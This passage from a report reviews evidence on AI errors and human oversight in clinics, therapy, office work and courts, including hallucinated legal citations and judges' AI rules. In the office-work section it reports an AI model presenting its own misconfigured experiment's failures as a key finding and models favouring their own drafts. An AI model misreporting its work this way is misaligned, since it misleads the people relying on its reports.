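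*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to officers with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that, without AI, about a third of visits had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error, rates high enough that even a fairly unreliable tool can help.

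OpenAI staff co-wrote that study. The physicians also judged care from written notes, so a tool that prompts people to write better notes could improve the ratings more than it helps patients.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 of their patients. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis or a death. The failure rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

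NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures but notes that it wasn't statistically significant. The decrease appears only after the adjustment; the raw rate was slightly higher with AI. The trial was also too small to show whether AI reduces treatment failures. The researchers had planned it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, and one of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that finding a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. AI Consult did improve the officers' written diagnoses and treatment plans, and it cost about 4 cents per patient.

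### What human approval did to the errors

In the randomized trial, six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 91.8% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed only 19.5% of the advice, and the physicians considered 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified.

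In at least 439 of those 716 unjustified responses, the officer wrongly failed to follow safe advice or followed only part of it. It must be at least that many because at most 82 of the responses involved advice that the reviewers hadn't rated safe, and at most 195 involved advice that the officer followed in full.

The opposite mistake was more visible with an earlier version of the tool, which officers had to open by clicking a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8%. Officers adopted at least part of that advice in 67 cases. In the expected-harm formula, the tool's error rate was 7.8% and officers failed to catch 58% of the errors, so potentially harmful advice entered the records of about 4.6% of visits.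 By the study's count, officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

Officers rejected 48 harmful recommendations, but in 362 other visits they kept their own risky plan despite helpful advice from the tool. If all these cases were equally serious, patients would have been safer had the officers always followed the tool's advice.

The reviewers rated 78 of the 115 harmful recommendations as only minor concerns. In many of the major ones, GPT-4o had failed to object to a mistake the officer had already made. The study also had no control group, and GPT-4o relied on an officer to examine the patient and type up the findings. The results are still a warning against treating human approval as a pure safeguard, because the officers in these clinics had the final word and let through more than half of the AI's harmful advice, while blocking much more good advice than bad.

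Penda's experience is more encouraging about skills. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits that initially set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during their study, which suggests that officers learned to avoid the mistakes. By contrast, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after Polish clinics introduced AI for some colonoscopies, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of those they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The comparison wasn't randomized, so something else may have caused the drop. The timing of the AI's help may also affect whether people keep their skills, since AI Consult comments on a decision the officer has already made, while colonoscopy software points out a growth before the doctor has found it.

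### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust the machine. Researchers first described it in aviation, long before Dixon and colleagues warned judges about it. Most of the rules in earlier sections depend on people resisting this bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

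| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Under a rule that requires review by "a qualified person", some reviewers might therefore catch twice as many errors as others. The radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient was at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would also probably lose their trust.

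A citation can make automation bias worse by making advice more persuasive without helping doctors tell good advice from bad. In the study of 46 doctors, those who had the right answer kept it 92% of the time when the model gave wrong advice without a supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it included one. When the model's advice was correct, adding a citation meant the share who switched to the right answer rose from 34% to 77%.

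This result is awkward for the courts because their rules require lawyers to check that a source exists and supports the claim. A source can pass both checks and still lead to the wrong answer. For example, a real medical guideline may recommend a drug that is dangerous for a particular patient.

Automation bias doesn't appear in every trial. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared a report on each patient before a specialist saw them. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot, but did little better than chance. They took this as evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's conclusions, though the result would have been the same if the doctors had never read the reports.

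An employer could test its reviewers by inserting known errors into the AI's output and counting how many they catch. Ben Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they rely on human oversight.

### Therapy and prescriptions

Illinois doesn't let AI conduct therapy, however well it performs. The best evidence against such a broad ban is *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025), which tested Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. The trial enrolled 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half got access to Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among Therabot's users, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% and symptoms of anxiety by 31%, significantly more than in the waiting-list group.

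The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is easy to outperform, so it can't show whether Therabot works as well as a therapist or better than other friendly chatbots. It also didn't test AI alone, because staff from the team that built Therabot read its messages after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over concerns about a user's safety and 13 times to correct something inappropriate, such as medical advice.

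In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots messages from imaginary users with delusions, suicidal thoughts and other serious symptoms. The models responded inappropriately about a fifth of the time, compared with 7% for human therapists. One commercial therapy bot missed a hint that a user was suicidal and supplied facts about a bridge. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

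The two studies are compatible, because a chatbot can help most of its users and still fail badly in a crisis. A trial of Therabot's size could miss such failures. If a chatbot seriously harmed 1 user in 500, a group of 106 users would include no such case about 81% of the time. Illinois could allow monitored chatbots for milder problems and require them to refer users in crisis to a person, but its law has no category for such chatbots.

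The best-known accuracy figure for AI prescription renewals comes from the seller, Doctronic, the company in Utah's pilot. It reported that its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. Those visits didn't test renewals, and agreement with doctors would be a poor measure of them anyway. If doctors would approve 98 of every 100 renewal requests, software that approved everything would match their decisions 98% of the time but miss both patients who needed to stop the drug. An independent test would have to include many patients who need to stop, such as people whose kidneys have deteriorated since the last prescription, and count how many the software flagged.

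A small trial offers some support for letting software adjust medication within limits that a clinician has set. Nayak and colleagues (2023) gave 16 people with type 2 diabetes a voice assistant that told them how to change their insulin dose. Their median time to reach the right dose was 15 days, while most of a similar group under ordinary care hadn't reached it after eight weeks. The trial had 32 participants, far too few to detect a rare but dangerous overdose.

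### Office work

Two tests of office work seem to contradict each other. In the first, the best AI model now matches or beats a human freelancer on about two-fifths of projects. In the second, the same model did no task well enough that the testers would have accepted the work from an employee.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The agents got the same brief and files as the freelancers, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

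Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran the second test on its own work, which includes designing graphics and planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task.

| | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Freelance projects with a brief and files | Epoch's own research, writing and design |
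| Standard | At least as good as what the freelancer delivered | Everything Epoch expects of an employee |
| What the percentage measures | Projects that passed | Average share of the requirements met |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 82%, with no task fully meeting the standard |

The percentages measure different things, and work that meets 82% of Epoch's requirements still goes back for revision. That difference doesn't explain why nothing passed in Epoch's October round, which had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model with a 41.3% chance of passing each task would fail all 11 only about 0.3% of the time, so Epoch's tasks must be harder to pass than the freelance projects.

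One reason is that Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) dropped a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are therefore ones AI still fails, and they rely more on judgment and house style. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

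Some of the errors were much harder to spot than a cluttered chart. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A manager who read only the write-up could easily believe it. In the November round, models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model approve its own drafts.

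Epoch's decision about charts is a good example of using evidence to set limits on AI. Epoch tested the AI's work against the standard it sets for its own staff and handed over part of the task when the AI usually met that standard. Few of the company policies described earlier include such a test.

Neither study covers personnel decisions, for which the Proskauer model policy requires special consent. In a field experiment on hiring, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. This supports letting AI gather information for a decision that a person makes, but the experiment did not test whether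 AI should make the decision itself.

### Reserved tasks that these trials don't cover

None of these trials tests AI on denying insurance claims, although several states reserve that decision for clinicians. They also do not test software that alerts a therapist to a client's emotions, which Illinois appears to ban, or an agent that decides to dismiss an employee or negotiates with a customer unsupervised. The Therabot trial comes close to testing autonomous therapy, but staff read the messages.

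Insurance denials would be among the easier tasks to test. Researchers could give old claims, with the outcomes removed, to AI alone, to doctors with an AI summary, and to doctors with the full record. Specialists could then count the wrongful denials without knowing who had made each decision. Comparing the two groups of doctors would show whether requiring a clinician to sign off still protects patients when the clinician has read only a summary.

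## Records of AI errors in real use

Experiments measure how often AI makes mistakes on tasks that researchers choose. Counting the mistakes that reach real work requires collecting them, which is easiest for lawyers' mistakes because judges publish rulings about them. The best-known collection, Damien Charlotin's database, held 2,203 court matters on October 19, 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026. By November 23 the total had reached 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

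The total is good evidence that AI errors reach courts in many countries, but it can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain them or whether any court's rule has reduced them.

### What gets into the database

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025, when he noticed how little data there was on hallucinations in court. He finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to help extract and tag the details. He limits the list to decisions in which a court "explicitly found (or implied)" that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone isn't enough, but he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use.

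Some entries have much stronger evidence of AI use than others. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers admitted using ChatGPT. An October 2025 entry from a bankruptcy court in Georgia is based on the judge's remark that a case the court couldn't find "may be" an AI hallucination.

People can also invent or garble citations. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer couldn't explain them but denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court didn't determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) pointed out that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence still listed generative AI as the system involved. Anyone counting AI errors has to determine where a fake citation came from, which a court doesn't need to do if it requires filers to verify every citation.

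An entry also doesn't mean that a court punished anyone. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the database on October 12 and counted the American entries:

| American entries | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| Self-represented litigants | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, with a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyers, with a fine or fee award | 158 |

The median fine or fee award was $3,000. Self-represented litigants account for 59% of the American entries and lawyers for 39%. Lee's (2026) British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, has a similar pattern, with 64% of entries attributed to self-represented litigants, 18% to lawyers, and the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors. Self-represented litigants may use AI more often, or judges may check their citations more closely.

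The database names the AI tool in only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries. ChatGPT or another GPT model appears in about 57 of those, and a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Westlaw, in roughly 30 to 40. Disclosure rules that exempt Westlaw and Lexis therefore fail to cover some of the tools that produced these errors.

Besides fabricated cases, the errors include real authorities cited for something they don't support, which appeared in 933 of the 2,203 matters on the October 19 list (42%). *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's observation that the errors now often take the form of "false quotes" or false statements of law. These are harder to notice than a nonexistent case, so the database probably misses more of them.

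Other misuse involves no citations, so a citation checker would not catch it. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) summarizes a Guardian report on court cases with AI problems. In one, a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother in an assault case and asked for "the most tear-jerking" victim statement possible. The appeal judges condemned the practice but left the attacker's four-year sentence in place.

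### Why the count is not a rate

An error rate is the number of AI-assisted filings with errors divided by the number of AI-assisted filings. Nobody knows either number.

An error enters the database only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the ruling. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared three counts of American cases in early June 2026. Charlotin had listed 1,058, Lexis had put a warning on 889 and Westlaw on 797. Even among errors that judges had written about, the highest count was a third larger than the lowest.

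Some errors get past the judge. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge's order refusing to reopen the divorce relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, as winning lawyers often do, and the judge signed it. The wife appealed and pointed out the fake cases. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. If the wife hadn't been able to appeal, the order would have stood and probably nobody would have recorded the error. The headline of Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* quotes Browning, a former justice who expects more such cases.

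Detection of AI errors in court filings has probably improved since 2023, because judges now know what to look for and expect lawyers to help find them. In a Minneapolis case described by the ABA Journal, the court called it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't checked an opponent's citations, which turned out to be fake. More checking increases the number of recorded errors even if lawyers are not making more of them.

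The number of court cases in which someone used AI is even less certain than the number of errors. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from a company that sells software to lawyers, compares about 955 documented hallucinations with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023. That is about one hallucination per 42,000 cases, but the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI.

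Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Suppose 10 of 10,000 complaints cite a case that AI invented. If people wrote 10% of the complaints with AI, the error rate among those is 1 in 100, and if they wrote 98% with AI, it is about 1 in 1,000.

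The researchers calibrated their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, in which AI use is nearly certain. They then estimated how many new complaints resembled those filings more than complaints from before ChatGPT. This method may miss people who use AI carefully and whose writing looks different from the filings in the database. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* notes that the estimate of more than a third also holds for San Francisco and excludes debt-collection cases.

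The database counts cases but gives no rate, so people can read it in opposite ways. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026) cited the database's 239 American cases involving lawyers and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Charlotin told the ABA Journal in November that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

His quarterly figures for 2026 show the decline mentioned earlier, falling from 462 cases to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. The latest figure will rise because the quarter isn't over and old rulings keep turning up. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and November 23, so at least 33 of the new entries must be rulings from before October.

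The decline over the first three quarters is still encouraging. If AI use grew and courts caught errors at least as well as before, the error rate per AI-assisted filing must have fallen faster than the count. That would fit the experiments in which the best recent models rarely invented a source. But judges may also have become so used to fake citations that they ignore some without writing about them.

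### More plaintiffs without lawyers

The count also depends on how many people go to court without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analyzed about 2.8 million civil cases filed in federal court between fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 11.33% of the cases before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and 16.94% afterward, including 22.3% in the last quarter of the data.

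The average number of cases filed per quarter by people without lawyers rose 55%, from 4,152 to 6,423, while cases filed by lawyers fell about 3%. The share of cases filed without lawyers therefore rose mostly because more people sued on their own, and there is little sign that they would otherwise have hired a lawyer.

Because the share may already have been rising before ChatGPT, Cohen-Sasson used an interrupted time series, which fitted a trend to the earlier quarters, extended it past 2022 and measured how far the actual share departed from it. The share rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 3 points a year afterward. There was no clear jump at the release itself, as one would expect if people took up the technology gradually. Adjusting for the pandemic made almost no difference, and the rise also appeared in a separate model that adjusted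 for the court district and the type of case.

This design can't prove that AI caused the rise. If lawyers' fees had started climbing at the same time, for example, the graph might look much the same. The change was also uneven, with large increases in civil rights cases and declines in immigration and Social Security cases.

Cohen-Sasson looked for AI more directly by scoring 12,842 complaints from self-represented plaintiffs on three features of AI-written text: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like that before chatbots existed, so the study needs to be read by how much the share of such complaints rose afterward. It rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely and by 4.3 points among those on court forms, which leave less room for AI text.

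Among the freely written complaints since ChatGPT, those that scored as AI-like cited more law but did worse:

| | AI-like | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed, among cases that had ended | 61.1% | 53.6% |

AI may make weak cases look more professional, or it may encourage people to file cases they otherwise wouldn't have. The dismissal figures are provisional because many recent cases haven't ended. The federal court in eastern Missouri appears to forbid self-represented litigants to use AI. Cohen-Sasson opposes such a ban because it would be hard to enforce and might deny some people a remedy they deserve.

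More filers and more citations per filing both increase the number of fake cases, even if the tools stay the same. If a court's filings rose by 55%, each contained 37% more citations, and the error rate stayed constant, the number of fakes would more than double. But self-representation can't explain the whole increase in Charlotin's database. By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, although lawyers weren't filing many more cases.

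### Whether disclosure rules work

In the essay *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026), Ryan Walter writes that disclosure requirements "of all kinds are not working". Like Grossman and colleagues, he objects that such rules are redundant because filing unchecked citations already breaks Rule 11. He adds that a court learns that a disclosure was missing only after someone has filed the fake case.

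Walter reports that more than 1,500 AI hallucinations were caught in the United States in three years, over 650 of them in 2026. That count looks too high, because Charlotin's database listed 1,058 American cases at about the same time. Walter probably used a worldwide figure, since the database's worldwide total was 1,455 in mid-May.

Even a correct total wouldn't prove Walter's claim that disclosure rules have failed. Many of the cases come from courts with no such rule, and nobody knows how many fake citations the other courts would have received without one. Walter's reasoning would also imply that Rule 11 has failed, since it applied to every federal civil case in the count.

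There are better reasons to doubt that disclosure rules do much. Legaltech News' *Why Aren't Judicial Standing Orders Preventing Fake AI Case Citations?* (2025) attributes the continuing fake citations to orders that are too broad and ambiguous. Browning's point about hidden AI features also applies, because lawyers can't disclose AI they don't know they have used. These are reasons to expect the rules to fail, but measuring whether they do would require comparing similar courts with and without them.

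Federal courts are a good place to make that comparison, because many of them assign cases to judges at random and judges in the same courthouse often have different AI rules. A study could work like this:

1. Choose districts where some judges require disclosure and others don't.
2. Take a random sample of briefs filed after each case was assigned. Complaints wouldn't do, because plaintiffs usually file them before they know who the judge will be.
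3. Look up every citation, whether or not the judge noticed a problem. A judge who requires disclosure may also look harder for errors, which would make the rule seem to cause them.
4. Compare the share of briefs with at least one fake citation, and do the same for the period before the orders, in case the judges' cases already differed.

If 2% of briefs contain a fake citation when there is no rule, the researchers would need about 2,300 briefs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 1%. They would need more if briefs before the same judge tend to be alike. They should also separate rules that only require disclosure from rules that require someone to certify the citations, since certification could work even if disclosure doesn't. A lawyer who appears before several judges may follow the strictest rule everywhere, which would make that rule look less effective than it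 is.

### Filing a copy of every case

Walter would replace disclosure with a requirement to submit a copy of every cited case. The court's filing system would compare the citations with the copies and reject any document that lacked a copy. Walter argues that a hallucinated case has no text to submit and so "could never pass". The requirement has an advantage over a signature because it makes the filer find each case before the judge sees the brief.

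In *Mata*, lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and when the court asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also made up. Someone who trusts a chatbot's citation may well trust its copy of the case, and a filing system that only checks for a matching document would accept both the fake citation and the fake copy.

The court could prevent this by checking each citation against a reliable collection of decisions, but then it wouldn't need copies of most cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for these checks from the Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener. Only filers citing decisions that a free database lacks would still need to supply copies. *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (Lawyer Ex Machina, 2026) mentions a narrower proposal from Shay Elbaum, which would require copies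 only of unpublished cases. Elbaum's proposal is better because it covers the cases that a judge would have most trouble finding and requires much less paperwork.

Copies would also help software catch altered quotations by letting it search for the quoted words. They wouldn't stop a party from citing a real case for a point that isn't in it, which happened in 42% of the matters on the October list. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that such a citation can pass both a database check and a quick skim.

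Providing copies of every cited case would be a small burden for a law firm, which can download them as it reads. A tenant without a lawyer who wants to cite a decision available only on Westlaw might have to visit a law library or leave out a good argument. Courts could reduce that risk by giving self-represented litigants time to correct a rejected filing.

Lawyer Ex Machina mentions a proposal by Oliver Roberts to require courts to report all AI-related sanctions to the federal courts' administrative office. That would produce a more complete count than one researcher can, but would cover only the errors that judges catch and punish.

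### Medicine and firms

AI errors in medicine are harder to count than fake cases in published rulings. The FDA collects reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, including AI-enabled ones. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviews 429 of these reports. Handley and colleagues judged that AI may have contributed to the problem in 108 of them, and that another 148 contained too little information to tell. The reports cover only products regulated as devices, so they may leave out cases where a doctor followed bad advice from an ordinary chatbot.

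Malpractice and disciplinary records can also miss AI's role in an error. The National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database, records malpractice payments and disciplinary actions involving American doctors. But the record of a payment for a missed diagnosis may not show whether software suggested the wrong answer, and many claims settle without a published explanation. Finding few AI cases in such records would therefore be weak evidence that AI is safe.

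Doctors sometimes publish individual cases. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. The case shows that such harm can happen but not how often it does.

Medical research papers are easier to audit than medical care. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a check of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, including some from PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical research. The audit found a sharp rise in references to works that don't exist, conservatively estimated at 146,932 in 2025 alone. Unlike Charlotin's database, it didn't depend on someone noticing each error, and the total number of references checked is known. It doesn't show whether a fake reference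 ever harmed a patient. A similar audit of court filings would produce the error rate that the legal debate lacks.

Companies' errors mostly become public when an outsider finds them. In 2025 Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report on the welfare system after an academic spotted references to works that didn't exist. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) described AI hallucinations in a report about AI from KPMG, another big accounting firm. Both firms had published their reports, but an equally bad internal memo would probably never become public, because American employers generally have no duty to report one.

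Leaks are just as hard to count. Data-protection laws often require companies to give notice when customers' personal data leaks, but usually not when an employee gives a chatbot the company's own source code. The public learned of the Samsung leak because Korean media reported it. The main alternative to relying on disclosures and news reports is to survey employees, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

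## Cases in which a rule was tightened or lifted

The records of AI errors are too patchy to show whether rule-makers respond to them. A single rule change can reveal more, because one can often find out what the rule-maker knew at the time. In the six cases below, three federal judges tightened their rules after embarrassments involving AI, while a state office, an arbitration body and a legal regulator let AI do work that had been reserved for people.

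### Reading a chatbot's answers to a judge

Until late November 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel's guidelines for her federal courtroom in East St. Louis, Illinois, had no rule against using AI during argument. She had thought the point "went without saying".

That month Tom Applewhite appeared before Rosenstengel for a worker who accused US Steel of retaliating against him over a disability. When she asked her first question, Applewhite asked for a moment and explained that he was "just writing notes" into a system that pulled up his record, according to the order quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone*. She agreed because she wanted an accurate answer, and he then read most of it from his phone. He did the same after each later question. Some replies took 20 to 30 seconds, according to Raw Story's *'Almost entirely dependent'* (2026), which relays a Reuters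 report. When Rosenstengel asked whether he was using AI, he readily said he was. She told him to argue the case himself, but he kept using AI.

Rosenstengel changed the rule on her own authority, based on what she had seen at one hearing. Since November 30, the rule has barred lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI "when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial", under any circumstances. She called Applewhite capable and didn't punish him. She also dismissed the lawsuit, on grounds she said had nothing to do with AI.

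The judge complained that the lawyer hadn't stopped to check his answers for accuracy, though she didn't say that any were wrong. She also said he hadn't considered whether the arguments served his client. The order, quoted in *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom* (Oduah, 2026), adds that AI agents have no law license and lack the "embodied human knowledge and experience" that a lawyer's judgment requires, and a more accurate chatbot would still lack both.

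An accurate answer can hurt a client, too. Suppose a judge asks whether the worker accepts that his supervisor didn't know about the disability. A chatbot that searches the file might correctly reply that no document shows the supervisor knew. But a lawyer who remembers that a coworker could testify that the supervisor did know would refuse to concede the point.

Applewhite told the court that the AI retrieved information from his case files and that he would be very limited without it. In comments to Reuters, relayed by Raw Story, he added that it had no internet connection, worked from a decade of his own files and helped him represent workers against companies. If it worked offline from his own files, confidentiality was probably not a problem. His point about taking on companies is also fair. A large firm can send several lawyers to a hearing, and one can search the record and pass notes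 while another speaks. AI gives a lawyer working alone some of the same help.

Rosenstengel seems to have seen the difference between using AI to search the record and reading out its arguments, because she wrote that he wasn't using AI "merely to expedite his search through the record". Yet her new rule forbids both. She could have banned only the reading, although a judge can't easily tell from the bench which of the two a lawyer is doing.

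Her reasons also don't apply well to self-represented litigants, who have no client's interests to neglect and aren't expected to have a license or a lawyer's judgment. Read literally, the rule would even stop deaf litigants from using AI captions to follow a question while arguing, though she would surely make an exception for them.

In a footnote to the order, the judge asks "any AI agent" reading it to caution users who might be lawyers in court. In Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh doubts that the footnote will affect any AI program. A chatbot searching a lawyer's closed case files would have no reason to open the order.

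### Two judges whose staff used AI

In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals had told his staff not to use generative AI to research or draft opinions, but had not put the rule in writing. On June 30, 2025, his chambers issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research.

The company's lawyers wrote to the court three weeks later. Senator Grassley, who questioned both judges in this section, lists the lawyers' complaints (Grassley, 2025). The opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that nobody had alleged they said. It also attributed other quotations to decisions that didn't contain them, and described motions to dismiss as denied when judges had granted them. Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers wrote. His replacement opinion, issued on August 19, also denied the motion to dismiss, so the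 errors apparently didn't change the outcome, but the parties went seven weeks without a ruling they could rely on.

Grassley objected that the replacement never mentioned the withdrawn opinion. Neals (2025) replied that a footnote did. The footnote describes the earlier version as a preliminary draft issued by mistake and does not mention AI.

Neals's ban has hardly changed in substance, but he has now put it in writing and strengthened his review of drafts. It applies to all clerks and interns until the federal judiciary adopts permanent rules, and it exempts ordinary research tools in which AI is unavoidable.

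On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public court records. According to MeriTalk, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't in the case, misquoted the law and referred to declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Wingate replaced it three days later.

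Wingate (2025) now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff must attach Westlaw printouts of all cited cases to the final version. He mentions no earlier rule on AI for his staff and doesn't announce a ban.

Both judges blamed the release of an early draft without the usual review, which in both chambers includes a cite-checking tool. In their letters, they used almost identical words to say that the draft "should have never been docketed", so they may have had help from the same people. Neither judge reported testing how often AI-assisted drafts contained errors.

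If missing review was the cause, Wingate's remedy fits it better than Neals's. The printed cases should reveal an invented decision or an altered quotation from a real one, but the second clerk also has to compare the draft with the court's own record to catch a plaintiff who isn't in the lawsuit. Neals put his ban in writing, which helps people who misunderstood it but does little to stop people who ignore it. The intern had broken both the spoken ban and the law school's own rule.

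Neither remedy helps if someone can still post an unreviewed draft. A more direct safeguard would be software that blocks an opinion from the docket until the judge has approved that exact version. It would also catch bad drafts written without AI.

Supporters of AI thought Neals had overreacted. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that they argued AI can ease backlogs in courts short of judges and staff. David Kemp, who teaches generative AI at Rutgers Law School, called keeping interns away from AI a "knee-jerk reaction" and would rather teach them when to use it. The article presents the ban as a response to the mistake. Neals said the ban came before the mistake, but the criticism applies equally to keeping it.

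Judge Xavier Rodriguez offered some evidence for the critics. He timed himself writing 130 pages of findings in the usual way, issued them, and then had an AI tool draft findings in the same case. He concluded that the parties could have had an answer in two months instead of ten. That is an estimate from one case. Rodriguez had also already worked out the right findings, which made errors in the AI draft much easier to spot, so a judge new to the case would probably save less time.

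His own staff may use AI if they clear each new tool with him and check its output in Westlaw or Lexis. The 2025 *Internal Chambers Rules re Use of GenAI* of Judge Goddard, a magistrate judge in San Diego, require staff to run each draft order through a brief-checking tool before submitting it and to get her permission before uploading sealed material or victims' names. These rules let staff learn to use AI, but they depend on people following them as heavily as Neals's do.

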